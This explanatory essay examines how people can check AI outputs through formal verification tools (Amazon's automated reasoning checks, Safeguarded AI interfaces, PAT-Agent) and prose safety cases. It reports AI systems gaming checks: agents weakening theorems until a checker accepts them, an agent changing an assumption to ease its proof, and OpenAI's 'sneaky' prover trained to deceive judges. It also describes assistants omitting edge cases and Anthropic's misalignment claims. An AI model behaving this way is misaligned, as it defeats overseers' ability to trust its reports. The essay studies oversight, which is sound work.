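(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
(=> (not isFullTime) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

An employee writes that they have worked there for 18 months and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot replies that they are eligible, and forgets to mention that this depends on working full time. The translation is:

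```
premise:  tenureMonths = 18
claim:    eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

The solver finds one situation that fits the rules and the premise and makes the claim true, and another that makes it false:

| | isFullTime | tenureMonths | eligibleForParentalLeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | true | 18 | true |
| Claim false | false | 18 | false |

The verdict is SATISFIABLE, which means the answer is right under some conditions and wrong under others. A reviewer who opens the result sees the translation, a confidence score, and two scenarios, one where the answer is right and one where it is wrong. The scenarios differ in whether the employee works full time, so the answer is missing that condition. If the chatbot changes its answer to "Yes, if you work full time", the translation includes the premise `isFullTime = true`. The verdict then becomes VALID, and the result lists the first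 rule as support.

There are seven verdicts in all:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | A full-time employee with 18 months' service is eligible |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules and premises | A part-time employee is eligible |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | An employee with 18 months' service is eligible |
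| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules contradict each other | The employee works both full time and part time |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few of the translations agree | The employee has a full-time contract but currently works three days a week |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The variables can't express the text | The canteen closes at three |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the rules are too much for the tool to process | A very long answer |

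For an INVALID answer, the tool shows the reviewer which rules the answer violates. For an ambiguous one, it shows up to two competing translations and scenarios in which the difference between them matters. When an answer with several claims gets several verdicts, the tool reports the worst as the overall result, ranking ambiguity as worse than a contradiction.

The solver tests for IMPOSSIBLE before VALID because any claim follows from contradictory premises. This order guards against vacuous proofs like that of the earlier theorem about braking near obstacles.

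### What reviewers without logic training can do

The two-rule policy doesn't cover a full-time employee with three months' service, though readers of the handbook will assume that this employee is not eligible. If the chatbot promised this employee leave, the tool would return SATISFIABLE when it should return INVALID.

Generated scenarios are meant to expose such gaps. The tool produces a situation that the rules allow, and the reviewer marks it with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* uses almost the same case, a full-time employee with three months' service who is eligible for leave. A reviewer who rejects it explains why in ordinary language, and the tool proposes a change, which here could be a third rule:

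```
(=> (<= tenureMonths 12) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

This tool supplies cases and lists the ones most likely to be wrong first, whereas people in the robot experiments had to come up with their own cases to reveal an error. The reviewer still has to know the right answer. An employee with exactly 12 months' service isn't eligible under these rules, but AWS's documentation describes the requirement as "more than 12 months" on one page and "12+ months" on another.

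Scenarios consist of variables and values from the start, so they can't reveal mistakes in translating what users write. The main protection against those mistakes is the description of each variable, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may translate "2 years" as 2. A better description includes instructions to convert years to months and to use 0 for new hires. Reviewers test the translation by writing a question, an answer and the verdict they expect.

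A *fidelity report* compares the rules with the original document. It splits the document into numbered statements and links each rule and variable to the statements that support it. It also gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much of the document the rules cover and one for how accurately they represent it. The report should help a reviewer notice a rule that the document doesn't support, or a paragraph that never became a rule.

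AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced the newest aid, automatic repair, in June. One kind of repair changes the rules so that failing tests pass. The other rewrites unclear descriptions and merges overlapping variables, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`. It can also deal with names like `timelyReportingNotFeasible`, which contain a "not" and so lead models to drop a negation. A person must accept each change before it takes effect.

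### A repair that passes every test

An example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* shows why that approval needs care. Under one policy rule, an employee with at least 6 months of continuous service is eligible for parental leave. In one test, the chatbot tells a part-time employee with 8 months' service that they are eligible. The expected result is INVALID, but the tool returns VALID because no rule excludes part-time staff.

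The repair adds a rule that part-time employees are not eligible. It also deletes the old rule, because keeping it unchanged would make a part-time employee with 8 months' service both eligible and not eligible. All four tests now pass, and the walkthrough tells the reader to accept the changes.

But the deleted rule also made full-time employees eligible after 6 months. Unless another rule does the same, the tool can no longer confirm that anyone is eligible, and it returns SATISFIABLE for a correct "yes" to a full-time employee with 8 months' service. Restricting the old rule to full-time employees would have fixed the failing test without this loss.

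AWS advises reviewers to trust the test results over the list of changes, which in this case favours accepting the deletion. It also warns that repairs are designed to make tests pass and can drift from the source document, so it recommends comparing fidelity reports before and after. One more test, with a full-time employee and an expected verdict of VALID, would have exposed the problem. AI agents exploit a similar gap when they weaken a theorem until a checker accepts it, so a reviewer should check what a repair removes as well as what it fixes.

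### What the 99 per cent figure measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" at launch in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). According to a note in AWS's post on repairs, the figure is the share of correct verdicts *given an unambiguous translation*, so it leaves out the conversations that are hardest for the models to translate. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of the tool.

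An and colleagues used 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents and ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. No person had reviewed the formal rules. The answer deserved approval in 1,131 of the decisions. In the other 558, it was wrong, incomplete, contradictory or impossible to support from the document.

| Method | Good answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" |
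|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool, all three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's tool, two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| Amazon's tool, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Language model as judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |

"Soundness" here is 100 per cent minus the share of *all* decisions that wrongly approve an answer, so a tool that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. With the default setting, Amazon's tool approved 179 answers, of which 10 were faulty, or about one in 18. It also did not approve 85 per cent of the good answers.

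An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a company running a chatbot wants to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, so they also report the share of good answers that were approved. For a refund or a loan, having fewer false promises may justify sending most answers back for revision or to a human agent. But a reader who sees "99%" and a VALID verdict will probably assume that 99 out of 100 such verdicts are right, when in this test about 94 were.

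The soundness scores also overstate the advantage of Amazon's tool over a language model used as a judge. The tool approved a third as many faulty answers as the judge did, but fewer than half as many good ones. Good answers made up 94.4 per cent of those the tool approved and 92.4 per cent of those the judge approved. The researchers made most of the faulty answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, and they note that real chatbots may make different errors. Their version of the test data isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

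The tool's explanations seem to help chatbots improve their answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers with a VALID verdict rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. A small test gives some reassurance that repeated revision does not just teach chatbots to get past the checker. For 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents, the tool approved only one of the final revised answers, whereas four other feedback methods each approved between 9 and 14.

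Human review also helped in a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, where reviewers spent several hours correcting the formal rules. On 62 test cases, the tool then approved 20 of the 44 good answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 faulty ones, down from 2. The reviewers had access to about two-thirds of the cases, so the improvement partly reflects fixing known failures.

Some of the corrections required decisions about what the airline meant. The document offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travel anyway can claim it. It also says early on that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but lists exceptions much later. The language model turned the statement and the exceptions into rules without connecting them. When a test answer promised a refund to a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding,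 the tool returned the verdict IMPOSSIBLE and displayed the two conflicting rules. Someone who knows the refund policy can resolve that conflict without knowing formal logic.

The case study compared two sets of rules, not two groups of reviewers, so it doesn't show how many errors a typical human resources manager would find or how many good rules they would damage.

### A controlled study of a similar interface

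PAT-Agent, a research tool, has been tested in a user study with a control group. It builds a formal model of a system from a description in ordinary language (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One language model extracts the variables, the possible actions and the conditions for each action, which appear in tables that the user can correct. The user states requirements through drop-down menus. A second language model writes the formal model, and a model checker called PAT searches the system's possible behaviours for violations of the requirements.

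In one example, the requirement is that a car must never drive without its owner inside. PAT finds a counterexample in which the owner starts the engine and gets out, and the car drives off. PAT-Agent gives this to the language model, which adds the condition that the owner must be in the car. After up to five such rounds, the models PAT-Agent produced met every stated requirement for all 40 systems in a benchmark, up from 75 per cent before any repair.

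The user study had 20 participants with two to eight years' background in computer science, 14 of whom had never used PAT. Zuo and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups of ten, each with seven of the newcomers. Everyone received a ten-minute tutorial, documentation, a sample model and clear descriptions of four systems and their requirements. The systems were a file store, a sale between a buyer and a merchant, a river-crossing puzzle and the car. One group used PAT-Agent after an additional demonstration, while the other could use anything else, including language models.

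| Measure | PAT-Agent | Other tools | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per system | 12.9 minutes | 17.1 minutes | 0.012 |
| Requirements written correctly | 99.6% | 75.0% | below 0.001 |
| Reference requirements for which the model gave the expected result | 96.9% | 66.3% | below 0.001 |

These differences are large, and newcomers with PAT-Agent did as well as experienced users. However, the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. For the second measure, Zuo and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.0000002, but with ten people per group, their statistical test can't produce a value below about 0.00001. They probably made the mistake of counting each person's four tasks as independent results.

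The study supports the idea that tables and menus help people express a requirement they already have. Participants didn't have to decide what the requirements should be or notice that one was missing, and none of them was a layperson like a nurse or a lawyer. The control group also didn't get the demonstration, so the extra instruction may explain some of the difference.

An overseer would face another problem with PAT-Agent's repairs, which change only the model. Adding the condition about the owner improves the design of a new car. But if the model is supposed to describe an existing car, the real car can still drive off without its owner after the repair.

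### Two translations by language models

Amazon's solver can follow rules better than the language models around it. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Senior visitors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at $0.60 each and use each one as a dollar for up to half the fee, but doing so caps the discount at 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

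The solver returned SATISFIABLE, with a counterexample in which the visitor buys credits. The fee with credits is $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. They spend $32.125 before tax and about $35.34 after it, which is within the budget. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the answer "no", which would be correct if the visitor couldn't use credits, because the visit would then cost $35.75 including tax.

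The counterexample depends on the language model's interpretation of "the final expense" as what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the whole fee of $38.125 instead, the visit with credits would cost about $35.94, so $35.75 without credits would be the lowest price and the chatbot's "no" would be correct. The solver's arithmetic is right in both cases, and only someone who knows how the park charges tax can tell which interpretation is correct. A reviewer could settle this before the tool goes into use if they notice the ambiguity.

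The second translation is harder to supervise because every conversation needs a new one. Suppose a full-time employee writes that they started 18 weeks ago, and all three models record `tenureMonths = 18`. The tool then approves a promise of parental leave with the highest possible confidence and cites the correct rule. The confidence score measures agreement between models, so it stays high when they all make the same mistake.

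A translation can also leave something out. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID. The tool will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but the company's software has to check that list and treat it as a warning.

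AWS recommends keeping the supporting rules and scenarios of VALID answers for audits. An auditor who checks only whether the cited rule supports the claim will find nothing wrong with the promise to the employee who started 18 weeks ago. To catch the error, the auditor would have to compare the recorded 18 months with the employee's own words, and this would happen after the employee had read the answer.

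## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and its interface research

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, set out to prove that a whole AI system is safe to put in charge of something like a power grid, whereas Amazon's tool checks single answers. It also funds research on the interfaces people would need to check such a proof. Its £59 million comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research at the edge of what is technically possible. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

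### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original design in a thesis published in early 2024. He objected that tests of an AI system cover only the situations someone thinks to try. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every starting condition in a large, precisely described set. A "gatekeeper" would establish that limit before the system went into use, by combining a world model, a safety specification that sets the limit in that model, and a proof certificate showing that the AI system stays within it.

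AI models would help produce all three. People would review every change to the world model and the specification, while a formally verified checker would check the certificates. Dalrymple limited the AI models that help write world models and specifications to roughly human ability, but allowed those that search for proofs to be far more capable, since a checker can reject any faulty proofs.

His sample specification shows how many problems a reviewer may need to catch. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. It doesn't specify a time period. If the world model covers one day and the days are independent, the limit allows about a 3.6 per cent chance of harm per year. The specification also treats an accident that harms one person the same as one that harms a thousand.

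The comparison with doing nothing is harder to judge. Suppose the AI runs a power grid that would fail within an hour if nobody ran it. If the AI did nothing, that failure would harm people, so a blackout the AI causes doesn't count if it harms only those same people. The human operators whom the AI replaces might be a sensible baseline, but someone has to notice that the specification uses a different one.

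### What the 2025 call asked for

In February 2025 ARIA invited software teams to build the programme's interfaces. The call for proposals lists these uses, among others:

- drawing out safety specifications from people with different stakes in a system
- writing world models and specifications together with AI assistants
- auditing, reviewing and editing scientific models
- revising a model or specification after a counterexample
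- reviewing proven guarantees together with sample trajectories, which are example runs of the system
- monitoring a running system for observations that don't fit the world model

The last item addresses a weakness of any proof about the physical world. If a proof assumes that a refrigerated lorry never gets warmer than 8 °C and a sensor reads 11 °C, the guarantee no longer applies, and the people relying on it need to know at once.

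The interface teams shared £14.2 million with the teams building the underlying software, such as the proof checker and the database. ARIA expected to fund three to six teams across both areas and to review their progress after a year. It would judge the interfaces by how the programme's own research teams rated the relevance, usefulness and performance of their features.

These reviews can reveal a lot about how well the tools work in practice. A mathematician who spends months with an editor will know whether it loses work or can't express a model. The reviewers are also varied. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, with titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", as well as teams working on practical applications and six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy.

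But the reviews don't measure whether a hospital manager or a regulator would find a mistake in a specification. A reviewer can like an interface and still overlook an error, much as participants in the capture-the-flag experiment tended to prefer English text but judged it no more accurately than formulas. Researchers could test this by, for example, giving supply-chain managers models with known errors and counting how many errors they find and how many sound rules they reject. Such a test would have fitted the programme's aim, since Dalrymple had wanted a tool that domain experts who are not mathematicians could use.

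### Why the plan changed

The programme had earmarked £18 million for an organisation that would train AI models to work with the gatekeeper. ARIA cancelled this plan in late 2025 and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

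Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, gave a second reason in the new thesis of May 2026. The original plan was written in the hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, and she now considers a timely agreement less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, and it dropped a planned round of funding for AI systems that control physical processes.

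The new plan gives interfaces a larger role because Ammann wants people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, since trust in the results will depend mainly on these once AI agents write the proofs. But the robot experiments suggest that people often aren't good at finding errors there when they have only the specification to read.

### What auditing and oversight would need on screen

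Ammann defines *auditing* as building justified confidence in specifications and assumptions, with software that brings edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to people's attention. An example in Ink & Switch's *ARIA SgAI Notebook* (2026), a collection of posts by the programme's researchers, shows what this might involve. An AI system manages a delayed vaccine shipment whose container is getting warmer. It may continue the journey, pause it in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock. Among the things it must never do are:

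- deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment
- choose an action that increases the risk of the vaccine getting too warm
- divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one

Particular cases reveal gaps in these rules. If the lorry has broken down in the sun, every available action may carry some risk, and the reader has to know what the second rule compares that risk with. Holding every batch in quarantine forever would satisfy all three rules, because the system tries to minimise running out of vaccine but the rules don't forbid it. An auditing screen would have to produce such cases, show them beside the relevant rule and let the reader decide. It would also have to list the assumptions behind each guarantee, such as how long a route takes, with the source of each figure.

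*Scalable oversight*, in Ammann's sense, means keeping a grounded understanding of research that moves orders of magnitude faster than people are used to. Suppose AI agents make 5,000 changes to the vaccine project overnight. Most affect only proofs, which the checker has already accepted. Ten affect a specification or an assumption, and one of these lowers the assumed chance of a refrigeration failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A useful screen would list those ten first. For the refrigeration figure, it would show which agent changed it, what evidence the agent gave and which proofs fail with the old figure. A person could then judge whether the agent had new evidence about refrigeration failures or had changed the figure only to make its proof easier.

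Ordinary version control, which tracks changes to lines of text, can't supply all of this. Ammann wants a database that stores specifications and proofs as structured objects, keeps the agents' failed attempts, and reports which constraint two conflicting changes violate. These are plans for the software behind the interface.

### What the teams have built

HASH, a software company, leads the interface work. *Tenfold*, by the research lab Ink & Switch, lists the group's other members as Ink & Switch, the Topos Institute and a programming laboratory at the University of Michigan. The table also includes alifib, which came from the programme's theory side.

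| Tool | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| Petrinaut (HASH) | Draw and simulate models of processes | Working and open source, with a public demonstration |
| CatColab (Topos Institute) | Build formal models collaboratively | Working well enough for Ink & Switch to show it running inside its own software |
| Brunch (HASH) | Interview a user and write a specification | Early version, which HASH does not yet recommend using |
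| alifib | Write proofs and run programs as diagrams | Working in a browser, described by its developers as experimental |
| GAIOS (Ink & Switch) | Connect the programme's modelling tools | In development when announced |

Brunch comes closest to the aim of drawing specifications out of people. HASH's *Brunch* describes how the tool starts from a rough project idea and asks the user about background, design, requirements and acceptance criteria. The result is a "structured specification", which someone may still have to translate into a formal language before a checker can use it.

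In alifib, the record of a program's run is a diagram that the user can inspect. One example starts with the word "abab" and a rule that turns "ab" into "ba". The user clicks on a place where the rule applies, and after three steps the word is "bbaa". The finished diagram shows the path each letter took. It is a proof trace with no hidden steps, but a million-step trace would be no easier to read as a diagram than as code.

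According to Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS*, GAIOS should eventually let these tools share documents, with a history of changes and control over who can see what.

HASH and Ink & Switch introduced their tools through demonstrations that did not report how many errors users find or miss. HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains, which helps in deciding what to build but doesn't test the tools. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer describe the difficulty of choosing how much to show. A process that people describe in 10 steps may really have 50 steps and 20 branches. They also found that colleagues could use the words "model" and "specification" for some time before noticing that they meant different things.

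### Inspecting a gas tank in Petrinaut

Petrinaut displays models as *Petri nets*. Circles hold tokens, which stand for things such as lorries or units of gas, and rectangles stand for events. An event can happen when the circles leading into it hold enough tokens. When it happens, it removes those tokens and adds others to the circles it leads to.

In September 2026 Ink & Switch published a worked example from HASH about a supplier that keeps a factory's nitrogen tank filled. The tank holds up to 54 units and starts with 42. The factory draws gas, and some boils off because heat leaks in. When the level falls to 15, the supplier orders a load of 12 units, with at most two loads on order at once.

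A second version of the model changes only the ordering rule. The supplier now sends a load after every 8 units that the factory draws. This sounds reasonable, since each load is larger than the amount drawn. To inspect the rule, a user can ask whether any sequence of events leaves the tank empty with no order on its way. A program can answer by starting from the initial state, trying every possible event and recording each new state until no more appear. If this version also starts with 42 units, one such sequence is:

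| Event | Gas in tank | Drawn since last order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42 | 0 |
| The factory draws 7 units | 35 | 7 |
| The factory closes for a holiday and the rest boils off | 0 | 7 |
| The factory reopens | 0 | 7 |

The supplier won't send a load until the factory draws an eighth unit, which it can't do because the tank is empty, so production never restarts. At the boil-off rate used in a later version of the model, 0.16 units an hour, the 35 units would be gone in about nine days. A factory manager could recognise this problem without knowing formal logic, even though the rule that causes it looks sensible as written.

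The same method can produce a reassuring answer that is wrong about real tanks. In the first version, a safety valve opens only when the tank is full. The supplier orders at 15 units or below and never has more than two loads on order, so deliveries can't raise the level above 15 + 12 + 12 = 39. The tank starts at 42 and has room for 54, so it never fills and the valve never opens. The proof is valid for the model, but in a real tank pressure builds up as the liquid warms, and the valve can open while there is still space. A gas engineer might object immediately, but only if the interface shows what makes the valve open as well as the conclusion that it never opens.

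Later versions are more realistic. One adds random timing and a second customer who shares the tanker. In that version, the tanker takes six hours on average to reach the first factory, but the formula for random times makes about one journey in 60 take less than six minutes. A reviewer who knows the roads can reject that assumption, and the most detailed version uses more plausible journey times. The most detailed version also lets gas levels and pressure vary continuously, so the valve opens as it would in practice.

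In a more realistic model, the tank's level can be any number, so a program can't list every state and the exhaustive check no longer works directly. HASH describes proofs for such models as an open research problem. Simulation can estimate how often the gas runs out, with special methods for very rare events, but it can't provide the guarantee that the gatekeeper was supposed to give. The examples also use fixed rules for ordering and maintenance. Replacing the ordering rule with a neural network would add the problem of verifying the network.

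### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

No tool can work out from a model whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is acceptable. Dalrymple's original design gave this decision to a "sociotechnical gate", in which groups with different interests would discuss risks and specifications and then approve or reject each use of an AI system. Ammann kept the aim and says that how to achieve it is an open problem. She wants specifications to reflect something close to what the people affected "would endorse on reflection".

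The programme is interested in mathematical methods for combining people's preferences. Suppose two regions share a supply of vaccine. Compared with no agreement, plan A is worth 10 points to one region and 1 to the other, while plan B is worth 5 and 4. Adding the points favours plan A, by 11 to 9. Multiplying them, as the Nash bargaining solution does, favours plan B, by 20 to 10. Choosing a method therefore involves a judgement about fairness, which the people affected need to be able to see and dispute. The same is true of the decision to treat shortages as something to minimise in the vaccine example.

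Ammann also wants an outside party, such as a regulator, to be able to confirm that a proof is about the system in use. Companies may want to allow this without revealing confidential details, and cryptography offers ways to prove that a certificate is valid while hiding some of its contents. An overseer loses little if the proof is hidden, as long as a checker has accepted it, but Ammann wants people to audit the assumptions, which they could not do if the assumptions were hidden.

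### Objections to the approach

Dalrymple designed the programme to answer three objections, one of which is that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. His reply was to build tools with which experts could describe one domain at a time, instead of seeking a universal definition of safety. The vaccine rules show that some requirements can be precise, but also that precise rules can omit what matters most. The gas tank example shows that a proof may no longer be available once the model is realistic enough.

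Another objection is that provably safe systems would perform too poorly to compete. Dalrymple planned to respond by demonstrating, in simulation, a verified AI controller that outperformed unverified ones. The cancelled £18 million was meant to pay for the training methods behind that demonstration. ARIA now expects better general-purpose models to close the gap. That may well happen with software, where AI systems already write long proofs, but it remains a prediction for the control of physical systems.

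Critics might also doubt that anyone would choose such systems while unrestricted AI is available. Dalrymple calculated that developers might agree to wait if the method took less than 15 years and offered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. ARIA has since conceded part of this objection by acknowledging that risky AI systems had become openly available, contrary to the plan's assumption. It has moved on to defending software against them.

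Ammann also points out that although the programme doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, how much they can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A checker protects people from an agent that writes a false proof, but not from an assistant that selectively leaves out edge cases, such as the factory closing for a holiday.

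## Arguments in prose: AI safety cases and solutions written for human judges

AI companies cannot yet prove that their most capable models are safe, so they argue in prose that the models are safe. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. Part of it is a *safety case* about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers have to judge its reasoning as well as its assumptions.

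### What a reader of prose has to check

Here is a short argument for letting a chatbot manage customers' bank accounts:

1. The chatbot caused no harm in 10,000 test conversations.
2. A chatbot that causes no harm in so many conversations is safe.
3. A safe chatbot can manage customers' accounts.

The words change meaning between steps, even though each sentence sounds reasonable. The testers may have counted only offensive replies as harm, whereas a customer would also count a payment to the wrong person. "Safe" means safe to talk to in step 2 and safe to trust with money in step 3. In Lean, the author would have to define "harm", and the same definition would apply at every step. People would still have to judge whether the definition is a good one, but they would know where to find it.

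Any step of a prose argument can contain an error, so a reader has to check them all. If a reader judges 99 steps in 100 correctly, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging a 50-step argument without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. In a formal argument, a proof checker verifies each step.

Good writing can also make a bad step look sound. Style doesn't affect a checker, but readers use it as a clue to correctness, often reasonably, because careful people tend to write carefully. The clue is no longer useful when the author is a language model that writes fluently whether or not it is right.

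### How people judge short mathematical proofs

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, even though exact definitions should make mathematics the easiest case for human judges. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

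Such disagreements can arise when a proof leaves out a justification. For example, a proof might swap the order of two limits without explanation. This can change the result, as with m/(m + n), which tends to 1 if m goes to infinity first and to 0 if n does. In many other cases the swap is harmless. One mathematician may accept an unexplained swap because a standard theorem allows it in that case, while another considers the proof invalid until the author cites the theorem. Lean avoids this disagreement by requiring a justification every time.

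The 2013 result concerns a single argument. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the unusual arguments. An argument about an AI system is closer to these, since it mixes test results, forecasts and expert opinion, and its readers have no long tradition of judging such mixtures.

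People with less training do worse. Weber (2008) recounts a study in which 13 undergraduates studying mathematics assessed a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them for legitimate mathematical reasons, so counting rejections alone would have tripled the group's apparent success at finding the flaw. Other research that Weber summarises found that trainee primary school teachers often accepted a proof because of its form rather than its content. In another study, participants performed at about chance level at first but improved when an interviewer's questions made them reflect. That suggests an overseer could be helped simply by having someone ask why each step follows.

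### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to make the writing itself easier to judge. They used school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They call a solution *legible* if readers can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

Researchers first trained a model with rewards only for correct final answers. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones when the solutions came from before this training, but were noticeably slower and less accurate with those that came after it. Their accuracy fell most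 on questions the model could not reliably solve, where a human check matters most.

The remedy is a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how convincing they are. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. Then they train the prover, assigning it a "helpful" or "sneaky" role at random. It should convince the verifier in both roles, with a correct solution when helpful and an incorrect one when sneaky. The next round's verifier also trains on these new solutions, including incorrect ones that the previous verifier scored highly.

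The most successful version of the reward compares each solution's score with the average for other solutions to the same problem. For a solution that scores 0.8 above or below this average, the rewards are:

| Role and solution | 0.8 above average | 0.8 below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | +0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful, incorrect | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky, incorrect | +0.8 | −1 |

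A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns nothing but a penalty, so the helpful prover has to learn to explain itself.

Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound, with a single flaw. In one of the researchers' examples, the solution translates words into equations incorrectly. To illustrate this kind of flaw, suppose Ana is four years older than Ben, their ages add up to 20, and the problem asks for Ana's age. A sneaky solution could call Ana's age a and write Ben's age as a + 4. Then a + (a + 4) = 20, so a = 8. The algebra is right, and the ages 8 and 12 do add up to 20 and differ by four, but Ben should be 8, not Ana. A proof checker would accept the algebra, because the mistake is in the specification.

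As the rounds went on, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were as legible as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that it could shrink if one model solved the problem in whatever way worked best and another turned the result into a readable explanation. But the explanation could then differ from the original solution, just as the readable version of the Navier–Stokes proof can differ from the checked one.

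Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, although this comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. The same process produced both a model that is easier to check and one that is better at deceiving its judges. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and kept training until fewer than one in five of its answers were correct. Most verifiers became harder to fool over several rounds, but a pilot study found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

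The size of the verifier matters too. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and people found the solutions hard to follow. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have helped in the two unsuccessful cases.

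An overseer has more than 45 seconds, but the method also needs problems with known answers, and nobody knows in advance whether a new AI model is safe. The researchers hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them, but they used only one set of problems and did not test this.

Another approach gives the judge two opposing arguments. Kirchner and colleagues report that earlier experiments with such debates had mixed results. In one, a debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text when their time was limited. In another, people judged better after a debate than after "consultancy", in which they hear from only one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A company's safety case resembles consultancy because the company chooses the conclusion and writes the only argument, though outside reviewers can argue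 the other side.

Since 2024, this kind of test has also become inadequate for machine-written reasoning. The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem could rely on Lean to check the steps of the proof, but reviewers of a safety case have no such tool.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In October 2026 it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section under review argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, each of which asks the reader for a different judgement:

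| Anthropic's claim, in brief | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Whether tests bring out everything a model can do |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little harm | Whether past incidents are a guide to future ones |
| 3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown is very unlikely | Whether the tests would have revealed it |
| 4. Severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in some contexts will do little harm | Whether the tests included the contexts that matter |
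| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | How well the safeguards work |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3 | How they would perform against a model that is misaligned throughout |
| 7. The analysis of threats is sufficient | Whether it overlooks a route to catastrophe |
| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | Who could cause it, and whether anyone would notice |

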